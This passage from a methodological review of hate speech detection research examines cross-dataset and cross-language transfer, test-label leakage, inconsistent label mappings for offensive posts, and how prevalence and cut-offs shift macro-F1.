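| HatEval | 0.645 | 0.540 | 0.586 (PubFigs-L) |
| PubFigs-L | 0.618 | 0.504 | 0.566 (Stormfront) |
| Average | 0.653 | 0.534 | 0.641 |

The pooled detector beats every single-dataset detector on seven of the nine datasets. It does very badly on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, where a program that flags nothing would score about 0.40. Yuan and Rizoiu attribute this to that dataset's very specific labels, which is plausible, but they also report a different score, 0.50, for the pooled detector on the same tweets in a comparison with earlier papers.

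More importantly, that comparison misreports two of Swamy and colleagues' scores on Davidson and colleagues' tweets as 0.582 and 0.598, when the original grid has 0.756 and 0.731. Yuan and Rizoiu count five wins in eight comparisons with earlier work, but the correct scores give three.

### Training size and overlap

The row averages in Yuan and Rizoiu's grid partly reflect how many posts each detector was trained on. The two smallest datasets, with 1,251 and 5,018 posts, have by far the lowest averages, 0.42 and 0.41. The other seven have between 10,000 and 26,000 posts and averages between 0.55 and 0.60, and the largest does not have the highest average. A dataset with a few thousand posts may therefore seem useless for training only because it is small.

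To compare training datasets of different sizes fairly, researchers can draw a random sample of the same size from each, ideally with the same number of hateful posts, and repeat the draw a few times. This discards data, but often lowers performance only slightly. In *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022), Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz found that a detector trained on a fifth of their training data retained 98% of its performance in English and 97% in Turkish. If the smallest dataset is tiny, it is better to report its results separately than to cut all the others down to its size.

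Researchers reuse each other's posts, so datasets can overlap, and this overlap is easier to miss than duplicates within one dataset. For example, a dataset of sexist tweets called "Call me sexist, but" includes tweets from Waseem and Hovy's collection with new labels. A detector trained on it and tested on Waseem and Hovy's dataset will be tested on some of its training posts. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) merged 13 datasets, including these two. They removed near-duplicates by comparing tweets after reducing every word to its dictionary form. Every leave-one-dataset-out test should remove near-duplicates across datasets as well as within them.

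Two datasets can also be closely related without sharing any posts. The same team built the Gab and Reddit datasets in Yuan and Rizoiu's grid, using the same keywords and labelling procedure. Detectors trained on one score 0.81 and 0.84 on the other, while the best score from any other single dataset is 0.67 on Gab and 0.60 on Reddit. Detectors trained on a pool of eight datasets also score highest on these two, but each time the pool included the related dataset. For Reddit, using the pool instead of Gab alone raised the score by less than one point. Without the Gab and Reddit scores, the pool's average drops from 0.65 to 0.59. A test of how a detector will do on an unrelated dataset should therefore exclude from training any dataset related to the test set.

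Yuan and Rizoiu selected the tweets to label for PubFigs-L with a detector trained on the other eight datasets. They took every tweet it flagged and an equal number that it did not flag. Annotators found only 12% of the tweets harmful, so the dataset contains an unusual number of that detector's false alarms, and scores on it aren't comparable with scores on the other eight.

### Tuning without the test labels

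Training a detector involves many decisions besides the choice of data, and each can leak information from the test dataset.

| Decision | How to make it without the test dataset's labels | What gives the labels away |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate and other settings | Keep the settings that do best on a validation part of the training datasets | Trying several and keeping the one with the best test score |
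| When to stop training | Stop when the validation score stops rising | Reporting the training round with the best test score |
| Cut-off | Use 0.5, or the value that works best on validation posts | Fitting it to the test labels, or to the known share of hateful posts |
| Which datasets to pool | Use all of them, or choose by their scores on other datasets | Picking the ones that transfer best to the test dataset |
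| Which version to report | Name it before testing | Running several and reporting the winner |

After each pass through the training data, Yuan and Rizoiu scored the detector on validation posts from the training datasets and kept the weights with the highest macro-F1. However, they chose between two ways of combining the outputs after seeing the test scores, which raised the score by about one point on average.

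Validation posts from the training datasets share authors, topics and search terms with the training posts, so tuning on them can favour a detector that relies on those similarities. A stricter procedure keeps back a whole dataset for tuning. With nine datasets, that means training on seven, making every tuning decision on the eighth and testing on the ninth. This leaves one fewer dataset for training and requires many more runs, but it tunes the detector for performance on an unfamiliar dataset, which is what the test is supposed to measure.

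The 72 printed scores can be used to estimate how much results improve when a researcher chooses the training data by looking at the test scores. If the researcher trains on only one dataset and picks whichever scores best on each test dataset, the average macro-F1 over the nine tests is 0.641. Picking the dataset with the best average on the other test datasets gives 0.589. The 5-point difference comes entirely from having seen the test scores. It also affects how good pooling looks, because the pool's 0.653 is 6 points above the choice made without those scores but only 1 point above the choice made with them.

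The cut-off can matter even more. When Swamy and colleagues trained BERT to tell whether an OLID insult was aimed at an individual, a group or something else, the usual cut-off gave a macro-F1 of 0.52. Lowering the cut-offs for the two rarer classes raised it to 0.62 without retraining. They took these lower cut-offs from the winning entry in a competition that used the same test set.

Using test-dataset labels for any of these decisions turns a held-out test into an adapted one, which is acceptable if the paper says so. A platform that can label 500 of its own posts can use an adapted test to find out how much those labels would help. On HatEval, Yuan and Rizoiu's method scored 0.645 when that dataset was left out of the training pool and 0.753 when HatEval's own training part was included. Karan and Šnajder likewise found that having at least some data from the test dataset's domain was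 important. A paper should not present the higher score as evidence about datasets without labels. It should state how many labels it used and for what, and compare the result with a detector trained on those labels alone.

### Fourteen languages

The largest recent grid crosses languages as well as datasets. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) fine-tuned the open language model Llama-3-8B on hate speech in each of 14 languages and tested every version on all 14. They controlled training size more carefully than the earlier studies, drawing about 4,500 hateful and 4,500 other posts from each dataset that was big enough. Five languages fell short, and Persian had the least data, with about 1,000 hateful training posts. Most test sets are also about half hateful, which makes scores easier to compare across them.

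They repeated the experiment with two smaller models and published the full grid of scores for each. With Gemma-4-4B, detectors averaged 0.88 in their own language and 0.55 in the others. Random guessing scores about 0.50 on a test set that is half hateful, so the typical detector did little better than chance in other languages. English was the best language to train on, averaging 0.64 on the others, and Malay, one of the five with too little data, was the worst at about 0.49.

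Some pairs did far better. Llama scored 0.85 on Hindi after training on Urdu and 0.80 on Persian after training on Arabic, in both cases matching the score from training on the target language's own data, though Persian's training set was small. Across all 182 pairs, the best predictor of a high score was the two languages' similarity in grammar and descent, with a rank correlation of 0.46 (1 would mean identical rankings). Overlap in the years of collection came next, at 0.35, while difference in training size had a weak negative correlation of -0.19. Each language has only one dataset, so poor transfer from Bengali to German may come from differences between the languages, the platforms or what each team counted as hate. Bokaei and colleagues acknowledge that they control for these differences only in part.

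They also pooled training posts. Every pool in the table includes training posts in the test language, so these are adapted tests. The averages over the 14 languages are calculated from the printed scores.

| Llama-3-8B trained on | Average macro-F1 | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test language only | 0.850 | | |
| All 14 languages, all training posts | 0.816 | Spanish, +5 points | Persian and Malay, -16 points |
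| All 14 languages, 2,000 posts from each | 0.824 | German, +3 points | Malay, -15 points |
| A cluster of languages that transfer well | 0.879 | Spanish, +6 points | None |

The paper's text describes the equal-sized pool as roughly harmless for languages with little data, but its table shows that adding data from more languages lowered scores by 13 points for Persian, 10 for Bengali and 15 for Malay.

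The clusters do better, but Bokaei and colleagues chose them by looking for high scores in the test grid, and this may account for part of the gain. They acknowledge that the result confirms a pattern and doesn't predict new data. When they removed each language in turn from its cluster's training data, almost all the gains remained. Some of these scores are hard to believe. A detector trained on Spanish, French and German reached 0.96 on English, the same as one trained on English, although training on French alone gave 0.78. The datasets for all four languages come from one group's compilations, so the next step would be to search them for shared posts.

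### Does pooling help through variety or through size?

A pool of datasets is larger and more varied than any one of them, so either difference could explain a gain from pooling. Separating the two effects requires a pool cut down to the size of a single dataset. Antypas and Camacho-Collados ran this comparison on 12 test datasets with several models, including BERTweet and TimeLMs, which were pretrained on tweets. The size-matched pools had between 1,146 and 5,290 tweets, compared with 58,213 in the full pool.

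| Model | Full pool | Size-matched pool | Best single dataset | New tweets: full pool | New tweets: size-matched pool | New tweets: best single dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 0.701 | 0.686 | 0.583 | 0.610 | 0.692 | 0.586 |
| TimeLMs | 0.707 | 0.640 | 0.610 | 0.637 | 0.706 | 0.593 |
| RoBERTa | 0.697 | 0.628 | 0.601 | 0.562 | 0.783 | 0.538 |
| BERT | 0.679 | 0.614 | 0.572 | 0.507 | 0.609 | 0.507 |

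In the first three columns of scores, variety seems to add between 3 and 10 points and size another 1 to 7. Antypas and Camacho-Collados conclude that both matter, but there are two reasons to be careful. The pools contain the training part of every test dataset, so a larger pool also contains more posts from the dataset it is tested on, and the gain from size may just come from adaptation. The size-matched pools were also balanced between hateful and other tweets, while the single datasets kept their own class mix.

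The second problem appears in a test dataset on prejudice against East Asians, where 97% of the test tweets are hateful. The best TimeLMs detector trained on a single dataset has a macro-F1 of 0.098 there. The one trained on the size-matched pool reaches 0.493, the same score as a program that flags every tweet. When this dataset is left out of the average, training on varied data no longer gives TimeLMs or RoBERTa an advantage. The advantage falls from about 4 points to 2 for BERT and from 10 to nearly 8 for BERTweet.

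The new tweets are the only truly held-out test in the paper. Antypas and Camacho-Collados collected them on two international awareness days in 2022, and one expert labelled them. On these tweets, every model in the table scored 7 to 22 points higher when trained on the small balanced pool than on the full pool, which was 11 to 51 times larger. This is evidence against the benefit of a larger training pool, but only 20 of the 171 tweets are hateful, so classifying one of them differently changes recall on the hateful class by 5 points.

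Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, offer cleaner evidence because they made their own training data, so they could vary one thing at a time. They had eight language models write texts about 34 identity groups in the voices of 2,285 invented speakers. Six automatic judges voted on whether each text was hateful, and the final training set has 67,452 texts, half of them hateful. The team then tested detectors on four benchmarks: HateXplain, Measuring Hate Speech, Davidson and colleagues' tweets (excluding those that were merely offensive), and HateBenchSet (whose texts were written by other language models). DeBERTa-v3, another successor to BERT, had an average F1 of 0.775.

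This is nearly a held-out test by the standards above, except that Zhang and colleagues used HateXplain's labels to set the threshold for calling a text hateful at four of six votes. The neighbouring thresholds worked almost as well, so the effect is probably small. HateBenchSet is closer to the training data than the other benchmarks, since its texts are also synthetic and cover the same 34 groups. DeBERTa scores 0.889 on it and averages 0.737 on the three human-written benchmarks.

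The strongest ready-made detector in the comparison, released by Antypas and Camacho-Collados, was trained on data that included HateXplain, Measuring Hate Speech and Davidson and colleagues' tweets. Its average of 0.785 therefore mostly measures performance on datasets it was trained on. On HateBenchSet, which neither detector was trained on, it scores 0.827 and DeBERTa scores 0.889.

To separate variety from size, Zhang and colleagues trained DeBERTa on smaller samples, always with equal numbers of hateful and other texts.

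| Training texts | Language models that wrote them | Identity groups | Average F1 on four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.645 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 1 | 0.708 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 34 | 0.726 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.724 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 34 | 0.747 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 5 | 0.764 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 10 | 0.743 |
| 34,000 | 8 | 17 | 0.756 |
| 51,000 | 1 | 34 | 0.765 |
| 67,000 | 8 | 34 | 0.776 |

Two thousand varied texts did as well as 10,000 less varied ones. With the number of texts fixed, using eight models instead of one to write them added 4 to 6 points, and covering all 34 groups added about 2. The paper attributes 10 points to group coverage, but that comparison is between sets of 2,000 and 10,000 texts, so it also includes the effect of size. With one writing model and all 34 groups, using five times as many texts added less than 2 points.

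In the table, a sample of 10,000 texts about five groups scores higher than one of 34,000 texts about 17 groups. Neither variety nor size can explain this, so differences of a point or two deserve little weight. The paper's text also gives different figures from the table for the six smallest samples, although it ranks them in the same order.

Real datasets differ in more than who wrote the posts and whom they attack, and some differences affect performance more than others. Toraman and colleagues trained detectors on hate about one subject, such as religion or gender, and tested them on hate about another, using data from a single project. The detectors kept 96% of their performance in English and 92% in Turkish. A change of subject alone therefore lowers performance only slightly when one team labels everything. The much larger drops between datasets must come mostly from other differences,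 and labelling is an obvious candidate.

Pools may also help simply because, as Yuan and Rizoiu suggest, a pool with more datasets is more likely to include one that closely resembles the test dataset. When they added other datasets to a dataset's own training part, they had gained most of the benefit by the fifth. On the present evidence, a few thousand posts from several dissimilar datasets are more useful than tens of thousands of extra posts from one. The losses in Persian, Bengali and Malay suggest that a pool can also be too varied, at least when it mixes languages.

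## How datasets disagree about what counts as hate

When a different team labelled the test dataset, a detector can lose points on posts it judged correctly by the standard it learned.

### Four sources of disagreement

The most obvious source of disagreement is the definition of hate speech. Davidson and colleagues note that the US constitution protects hate speech, while Britain, Canada and France prohibit it and tend to define it as speech that targets minorities and could promote violence or disorder. According to *xList-Hate*, datasets inherit such differences through their guidelines. For example, *DEFVERIFY* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) points out that HateXplain counts men and white people as possible targets of hate, while DynaHate excludes them. A detector trained on HateXplain may correctly learn to flag insults to white men, but every such flag is a false alarm on DynaHate.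 These differences are often hard to check because very few computer science papers state which definition they use, as *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) notes.

Datasets also differ in the categories annotators can choose from. HatEval has "hateful" and "not hateful", while Davidson and colleagues include an "offensive" category between the two. Anyone who tests a detector on both has to decide how to treat the offensive tweets, and that decision can change the score more than switching detectors does.

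Annotators can apply the same definition and categories differently. Davidson and colleagues' crowd workers tended to label racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but sexist ones as only offensive. Waseem and Hovy, who labelled their dataset themselves, made sexism one of their two kinds of hate. A label mapping can't reconcile the two datasets, because Davidson and colleagues' "offensive" category contains sexist insults alongside rap lyrics and ordinary swearing.

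The last source of disagreement is labelling error. Davidson and colleagues found a tweet labelled hateful that protested against a sports team's racist name. In a dataset of Wikipedia comments released for a Kaggle competition, "insult" and "obscene" are meant to be subtypes of "toxic", but Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, counted 301 comments labelled insults and 317 labelled obscene that were not labelled toxic.

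Small annotation error rates matter when hate is rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 posts are hateful and that annotators mislabel 2% of each class at random. A detector that classified every post correctly would get a macro-F1 of 0.95, or 0.88 if annotators mislabelled 5%.

Random errors lower the score of every detector, including one trained on the same dataset. The other three sources mostly lower the scores of detectors trained elsewhere, since a detector trained on the dataset can learn its annotators' habits. So if that detector scores well and all the others fail, a difference in labelling is a likely reason, but the detector also benefits when the same authors and topics appear in its training and test data.

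### One dataset, three mappings

The public file of Davidson and colleagues' dataset has 24,783 tweets, slightly fewer than the paper reports. *HateCheck* (2020), which presents a suite of short test posts for hate speech detectors, lists 1,430 of the tweets as hateful, 19,190 as offensive and 4,163 as neither. Researchers who need a yes-or-no label can treat the offensive tweets in three ways. The table gives the result of each, with two constant baselines calculated from the counts.

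| Treatment of "offensive" | Hateful | Not hateful | Prevalence | Macro-F1 of flagging everything | Macro-F1 of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not hateful | 1,430 | 23,353 | 5.8% | 0.055 | 0.485 |
| Hateful | 20,620 | 4,163 | 83.2% | 0.454 | 0.144 |
| Left out | 1,430 | 4,163 | 25.6% | 0.204 | 0.427 |

A program that flags every tweet gets a macro-F1 of 0.055 under the first mapping and 0.454 under the second, on the same tweets. This is partly because macro-F1 depends on the share of tweets that count as hate.

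The mapping also determines which detector scores higher. Suppose one detector flags exactly the 1,430 hateful tweets, and another flags exactly those and the offensive ones. The first scores 1.0 if offensive tweets count as non-hate and 0.22 if they count as hate, and the second scores the reverse. If the offensive tweets are left out, both score 1.0.

Studies that reduce these datasets to two labels count offensive posts as hateful, count them as not hateful, or leave them out. Dang and colleagues count them as hateful in Davidson and colleagues' tweet dataset, in HateXplain and in a Vietnamese dataset. *An Explainable DistilBERT-BiLSTM-Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* (2026) also counts the offensive tweets in Davidson and colleagues' dataset as hateful. *HateCheck* counts those tweets as not hateful, and *To Jev or Not?* (2026) counts HateXplain's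 offensive posts as not hateful. *SWE2* (2024) leaves out the offensive tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset and keeps 1,294 hateful and 3,925 legitimate ones.

In their study of 14 languages, Bokaei and colleagues counted posts as hateful only if they were labelled as hate. They took their English posts from the *english hate speech superset*, a merged collection that includes Davidson and colleagues' tweets and in which every dataset's categories had already been reduced to two labels. Whether a tweet counts as hateful can therefore differ between two large 2026 studies.

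Dang and colleagues' detectors have macro-F1 scores ranging from 0.144 to 0.919 on Davidson and colleagues' tweets. The lowest score comes from a model trained only on Spanish and equals the score for flagging nothing. A detector could score very well by recognising vulgar language, because annotators had judged 93% of the tweets that this mapping counts as hateful to be offensive but not hateful.

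The same doubt applies to the paper's main finding about small models. Adding machine-labelled web texts to the training data raised the F1 of a small Llama model by about 11 points overall, with the largest gain, up to 25 points, on this dataset. The model may have got better at detecting hate, or it may just have flagged swearing more readily. Scores for the three original categories would show which. Dang and colleagues warn that merging the categories is a simplification and may inflate recall on some datasets.

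Davidson and colleagues had argued from the start against merging offensive language with hate speech, because doing so wrongly counts many people as hate speakers, a serious charge given the term's legal and moral weight. Their argument is persuasive for anyone measuring hate speech but weaker for a platform that wants to hide all abuse. Their own labels also complicate it, because the offensive category contains sexist insults that other teams would call hate.

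Leaving the offensive tweets out avoids the question of whether they count as hate but makes the test much easier. Davidson and colleagues' best model had a precision of 0.44 on the hate class, mainly because it labeled about 5% of the offensive tweets hateful, compared with about 2% of the innocuous ones. Given those shares, removing the offensive tweets from the test would raise its precision to about 0.91.

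Training without offensive posts has another drawback. In *Modeling Offensive Language as a Distinct Class for Hate Speech Detection*, Kim (2025) trained RoBERTa on Davidson and colleagues' tweets under several mappings. The version trained only on hateful and clean tweets gave "deceptively strong binary results" that collapsed once the test included offensive tweets. By contrast, when Khurana and colleagues removed the offensive class from three training datasets, accuracy on *HateCheck*'s posts mostly improved. But those posts are labelled only hateful or not, so a detector gains by no longer having "offensive" as a possible answer. Few of them are merely offensive, so it also has far fewer chances to confuse swearing with hate than it would on a real platform.

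How a study maps labels can also produce its findings about transfer. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) uses a dataset in English, French and Arabic whose posts can carry several labels, including "disrespectful" and "fearful". It counts a post as offensive unless "normal" is its only label, which leaves 11.8%, 20.4% and 27.3% of the test posts in the three languages as not offensive. The paper identifies this imbalance as the decisive variable in how well detectors transfer between languages. That may be correct for these labels, but a narrower definition of offensive would have changed the imbalance and perhaps the pattern of transfer.

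### When a correct flag counts as a false alarm

In some datasets of implicit hate, the positive class contains only veiled hate, and the negative class contains openly hateful and offensive posts along with harmless ones. A detector trained on general hate speech learns to flag both open and veiled hate, so the openly hateful posts it flags in these datasets count as false positives.

Suppose a test set has 500 implicitly hateful posts and 500 others, of which 100 are openly hateful and 400 are harmless. Two detectors each flag 400 of the implicitly hateful posts and 40 of the harmless ones. They differ only on the openly hateful posts.

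| | Flags all 100 openly hateful posts | Flags none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The detector that misses all the open hate wins by 10 points.

Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, when they trained BERT on four general datasets and tested it on three implicit-hate ones. They reported recall alongside F1 because recall depends only on the implicitly hateful posts, so it is unaffected when openly hateful posts are counted as false alarms. That makes the comparison fairer in one respect, but a program that flags everything has a recall of 1.0. A better solution is to remove the openly hateful and offensive posts from the negative class before scoring, and to report the share of harmless posts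 flagged.

The problem is larger when the negative class contains more open abuse. It should be fairly small in the Implicit Hate Corpus, because ElSherief and colleagues filtered out most tweets with slurs or swear words before labelling. It could be much larger in the second of the three test datasets, which uses tweets from OLID, since a third of OLID's tweets are offensive.

### The same name for different categories

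Mapping categories by name assumes that "hate speech" means roughly the same thing in different datasets. Fortuna and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on six English datasets. They represented each word as a list of numbers, averaged the lists for the words in each message, then averaged the results for the messages in each category to find the category's centre. Categories whose messages use similar words should have centres close together.

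The names of the labels were a poor guide to how similar they were. Davidson and colleagues' "hate speech" was close to HatEval's "hate speech" and to "identity hate" in the Kaggle comments, but further from Waseem and Hovy's racist and sexist tweets. "Sexism" in Waseem and Hovy's data was closer to Kaggle's "toxic" than to "misogynous" in an Italian-organised competition on misogyny. "Toxicity" and "aggression", both meant as umbrella terms for hostile posts, were not close to each other.

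But this method measures vocabulary, which also depends on platform and topic. Two teams could apply the same definition, one to Wikipedia comments and the other to tweets, and still get distant centres. Fortuna and colleagues also found that Waseem and Hovy's racist tweets were the most homogeneous category. They took this as a sign that the category was well defined, but a simpler explanation is that one person wrote nearly all of the tweets.

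In a second experiment, Fortuna and colleagues ran Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's sister company Jigsaw, on every category. They mixed each category's messages with harmless messages from the same dataset and computed F1 on the harmful class. Perspective scored higher on the combined hateful and offensive tweets in Davidson and colleagues' dataset than on the toxic comments in the Kaggle dataset, even though the Kaggle dataset uses Perspective's own categories.

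That comparison is weaker than it looks because the two datasets have such different class mixes. Flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.91 on the tweets, 83% of which are in the harmful class, but less than 0.2 on the comments, about 10% of which are. Class mix can't explain another of their results, though. Perspective scored higher on Davidson and colleagues' hate speech than on HatEval's, even though flagging everything would score lower (0.41 against 0.59). Perspective does recognise Davidson and colleagues' hate speech more easily, perhaps because more of it contains slurs.

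### Do detectors follow the stated definition?

Matching datasets by their definitions instead of their category names should work better if detectors learn what the definitions describe. To check whether detectors do, Khurana and colleagues broke six datasets' definitions into parts, such as which groups can be targets, whether stereotypes and slurs count, and whether the text must incite hatred, violence or discrimination. They marked each part as included, excluded or not mentioned.

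Khurana and colleagues then fine-tuned two models, RoBERTa and a relative of BERT called fBERT, on each dataset and tested them on posts from *HateCheck*, which they had labelled with the same parts. If a dataset's definition explicitly includes threats of violence, for example, a detector trained on that dataset should recognise a simple threat against a group. Because the posts are short and obvious, they expected at least 80% accuracy on whatever a definition covers.

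Most detectors did not fully follow the definition of hate in the dataset they were trained on. Those trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweet dataset did well on incitement to violence but only moderately well on insults to groups, which are central to that dataset's definition. Those trained on HateXplain missed most hateful posts, whether or not HateXplain's definition covered them. Those trained on DynaHate did best overall but flagged hostility to white people, which DynaHate's guidelines do not count as hate.

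A keyword search of the training data suggested some explanations. In DynaHate, 746 training entries containing the word "white" are labelled hateful and 394 are not. Many of the hateful ones express white superiority, but a detector could easily learn to associate the word itself with hate. In Waseem and Hovy's data, "black" appears in only 64 posts, 11 of them labelled racist, so a detector has little chance to learn about racism against Black people. Khurana and colleagues also found inconsistent labels in Measuring Hate Speech, where one comment calling men trash is labelled hateful and two similar ones are not.

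Khurana and colleagues found no sign that datasets with similar definitions transfer better to each other, but differences in the share of hateful posts in the training data may have hidden an effect of definitions. They measured only the share of hateful posts that each detector found, which favours detectors that flag a lot. The detector trained on DynaHate, where more than half of the entries are hateful, did far better than the others, finding 90% of the hate in Davidson and colleagues' data and 95% in HateXplain's. When Khurana and colleagues made its training data less balanced, its performance on other datasets fell significantly.

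A dataset's published definition of hate is weak evidence of what a detector trained on that dataset has learned. The labels may not follow the definition, or the dataset may have too few examples of some kinds of hate that the definition covers.

### Relabelling 1,600 posts

The most direct way to measure disagreement is to label the same posts again. Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explain the Flag* to test a detector against the United Nations' definition, which covers any attack on people, or pejorative language about them, because of an identity factor. Their broad list of identity characteristics includes political affiliation, occupation and physical appearance. They selected 600 English, 400 French and 600 Greek tweets from existing datasets. Eighteen people from organisations that work on hate speech and digital rights labelled the tweets "yes", "no" or "unsure",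 with three people labelling each tweet.

The new majority label matched the original for 66% of the English tweets, 57% of the French and 72% of the Greek. Random labelling would match about half the labels on a roughly balanced set of posts, so agreement on the French tweets was only slightly above chance.

These figures are not error rates for the original datasets. Liartis and colleagues chose tweets to cover many kinds of identity and to balance the classes, so difficult cases may be over-represented. The Greek dataset was also originally labelled for offensive language rather than hate speech. Still, disagreement among the new annotators explains only a small part of the mismatch. Where all three gave the same firm answer, the original label differed for 29% of the English tweets, 42% of the French and 24% of the Greek.

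The original English labels seem narrower than the new ones. Liartis and colleagues found many tweets that are labelled not hateful in the superset despite clearly derogatory language about an identity. These could include sexist tweets that Davidson and colleagues' annotators called offensive. The French case is less clear, because they describe the original French labels as too narrow in one part of the paper and as including too much general aggression in another.

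Experienced annotators with a shared definition also disagreed. At least one annotator answered "yes" and another "no" for 29% of the English tweets, 10% of the French and 22% of the Greek. Liartis and colleagues therefore scored their detector, which combines the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with a vocabulary of derogatory terms, under four rules for borderline tweets. The table shows the English results, with a baseline calculated from the class shares.

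| Borderline tweets | Share labelled hateful | Precision | Recall | F1 on the hateful class | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 43% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Follow the majority | 50% | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| All not hateful | 27% | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| All hateful | 64% | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The detector's predictions are the same in every row. If every borderline tweet counts as not hateful, its F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.62, because roughly half of the tweets it flags become false alarms. Researchers would normally take a drop of that size between two datasets as a sign that the detector fails to generalise.

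### One definition or many?

Researchers disagree about whether the field should settle on one definition. Fortuna and colleagues argued in 2020 that most public datasets are incompatible because teams use so many definitions for equivalent concepts. They wanted future datasets to use clear, distinct categories, avoid new names for existing concepts, and arrange categories in a hierarchy so that others can combine them. On this view, researchers can't compare detectors across existing datasets without relabelling. Liartis and colleagues followed the same reasoning when they declined to treat the original labels as correct.

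Two of the three 2020 authors later co-wrote *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection* (Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues, 2022), which rejects the idea that a single definition of hate speech could serve every context. It argues that defining hate speech is a political act, because the definition decides which groups are protected and which speech is punished. Whether a word is a slur can also depend on who uses it and where. The paper therefore wants each team to narrow its definition and state the place, culture and values it reflects. *To Jev or Not?* similarly keeps each dataset's own definition, so its rules on whether reporting hate, quoting lyrics or reclaiming a slur counts as hate differ between datasets. Researchers can include such rules in the instructions to a prompted language model, but a fine-tuned detector has to learn them from its training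 labels.

Much of the dispute is about the purpose of a score. To show that one detector generalises better than another across five datasets, researchers need labels that mean the same thing in all five. But a universal definition wouldn't help a platform much in choosing a detector if the platform's own rules differ from it, because the platform needs labels that follow those rules.

The evidence raises problems both for adopting one shared definition and for allowing many. Liartis and colleagues' annotators gave opposite answers on 29% of English tweets, which suggests that a shared definition would still leave a good deal of disagreement. Khurana and colleagues' results suggest that stating a definition is not enough, because labels and detectors often depart from it. Allowing many definitions better reflects how people use the term, but a team that relies on its own definition still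 has to check that the test labels follow it, which requires relabelling at least some posts.

### Remedies and what they cost

Relabelling a sample of the test dataset is the only remedy that addresses all four sources of disagreement, but it also takes the most work. Liartis and colleagues trained their annotators, then collected three labels for each of 1,600 tweets, a total of 4,800 judgements, or about 270 per annotator.

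A simple random sample is inefficient when one class is small. Among 500 random tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset, only about 29 would be labelled hateful. Drawing, say, 200 tweets from each category and weighting the results by category size is better, but the estimate may still be rough. If 10% of the sampled offensive tweets were hateful under the new definition, the estimate for the whole offensive category would be 1,919 tweets, more than the entire original hate class, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, or 800 tweets.

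The sample must also include posts on which the detector and the original label agree. If a team rechecks only the detector's apparent mistakes, every corrected label raises the detector's score, and wrong labels that match the detector's output go unnoticed.

Language models can relabel posts far more cheaply than people can, but a test set relabelled this way partly measures agreement with the model. Almohaimeed and colleagues checked their detector against 500 carefully labelled examples, then used GPT-4o to relabel training posts that resembled the ones it got wrong. In one experiment they relabelled test posts too. A higher score on such a test could mean that the labels are cleaner or that the detector has learned to label harm the way GPT-4o does. Having people compare the old and new labels on a few hundred of the changed posts, without knowing which came from the model, would help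 to distinguish these explanations.

Scoring a detector under several mappings takes little extra work if the dataset still has its original categories. A detector that keeps its rank whether or not offensive posts count as hateful is a safer choice than one that leads under only one mapping. Kim's thesis suggests training on all three categories and merging the predictions afterwards, since modelling the offensive class separately did not make detection worse. The main risk is that researchers try several mappings and report only the one with the best score, so they should name the main mapping before testing. Using several mappings also can't fix disagreements within a category, such as sexist insults labelled offensive rather than hateful.

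Severity scales, like the one Measuring Hate Speech builds from ten ratings, avoid some of these forced choices. Researchers can use them to test whether a detector ranks worse posts above milder ones. Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues recommend scales because they can show which values a detector reflects. But ten questions take longer to answer than one, and researchers would have to relabel older datasets to get these ratings. A platform would also still have to choose a cutoff for removing posts, and that cutoff is also a definition of hate speech.

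## How class mix and cut-off move macro-F1

A detector can get very different macro-F1 scores on two datasets labelled in the same way, even if it tells hateful posts from harmless ones equally well in both. One may have a much larger share of hateful posts, or the detector's cut-off may suit only one dataset. Both effects follow from the formula for macro-F1, so readers can often calculate their size from the figures in a paper.

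### Macro-F1 as a function of prevalence

The F1 of a class is twice the number of texts the detector correctly put in that class, divided by the number it put there plus the number that belong there. (This is the usual formula with precision and recall, rearranged.) Let p be the prevalence, h the recall on hateful texts and n the recall on non-hateful texts. The detector correctly flags a share ph of all texts and wrongly flags a share (1 − p)(1 − n), so:

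F1, hateful = 2ph ÷ [ph + (1 − p)(1 − n) + p]

F1, not hateful = 2(1 − p)n ÷ [(1 − p)n + p(1 − h) + (1 − p)]

Macro-F1 is the average of the two. Balanced accuracy is (h + n) ÷ 2, which doesn't contain p at all.

The table applies these formulas to a detector that finds 80% of hateful texts and lets 90% of harmless ones pass. Its balanced accuracy is 0.85 in every row.

| Prevalence | Precision | F1, hateful | F1, not hateful | Macro-F1 | Always "hateful" | Always "not hateful" |
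|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 5% | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

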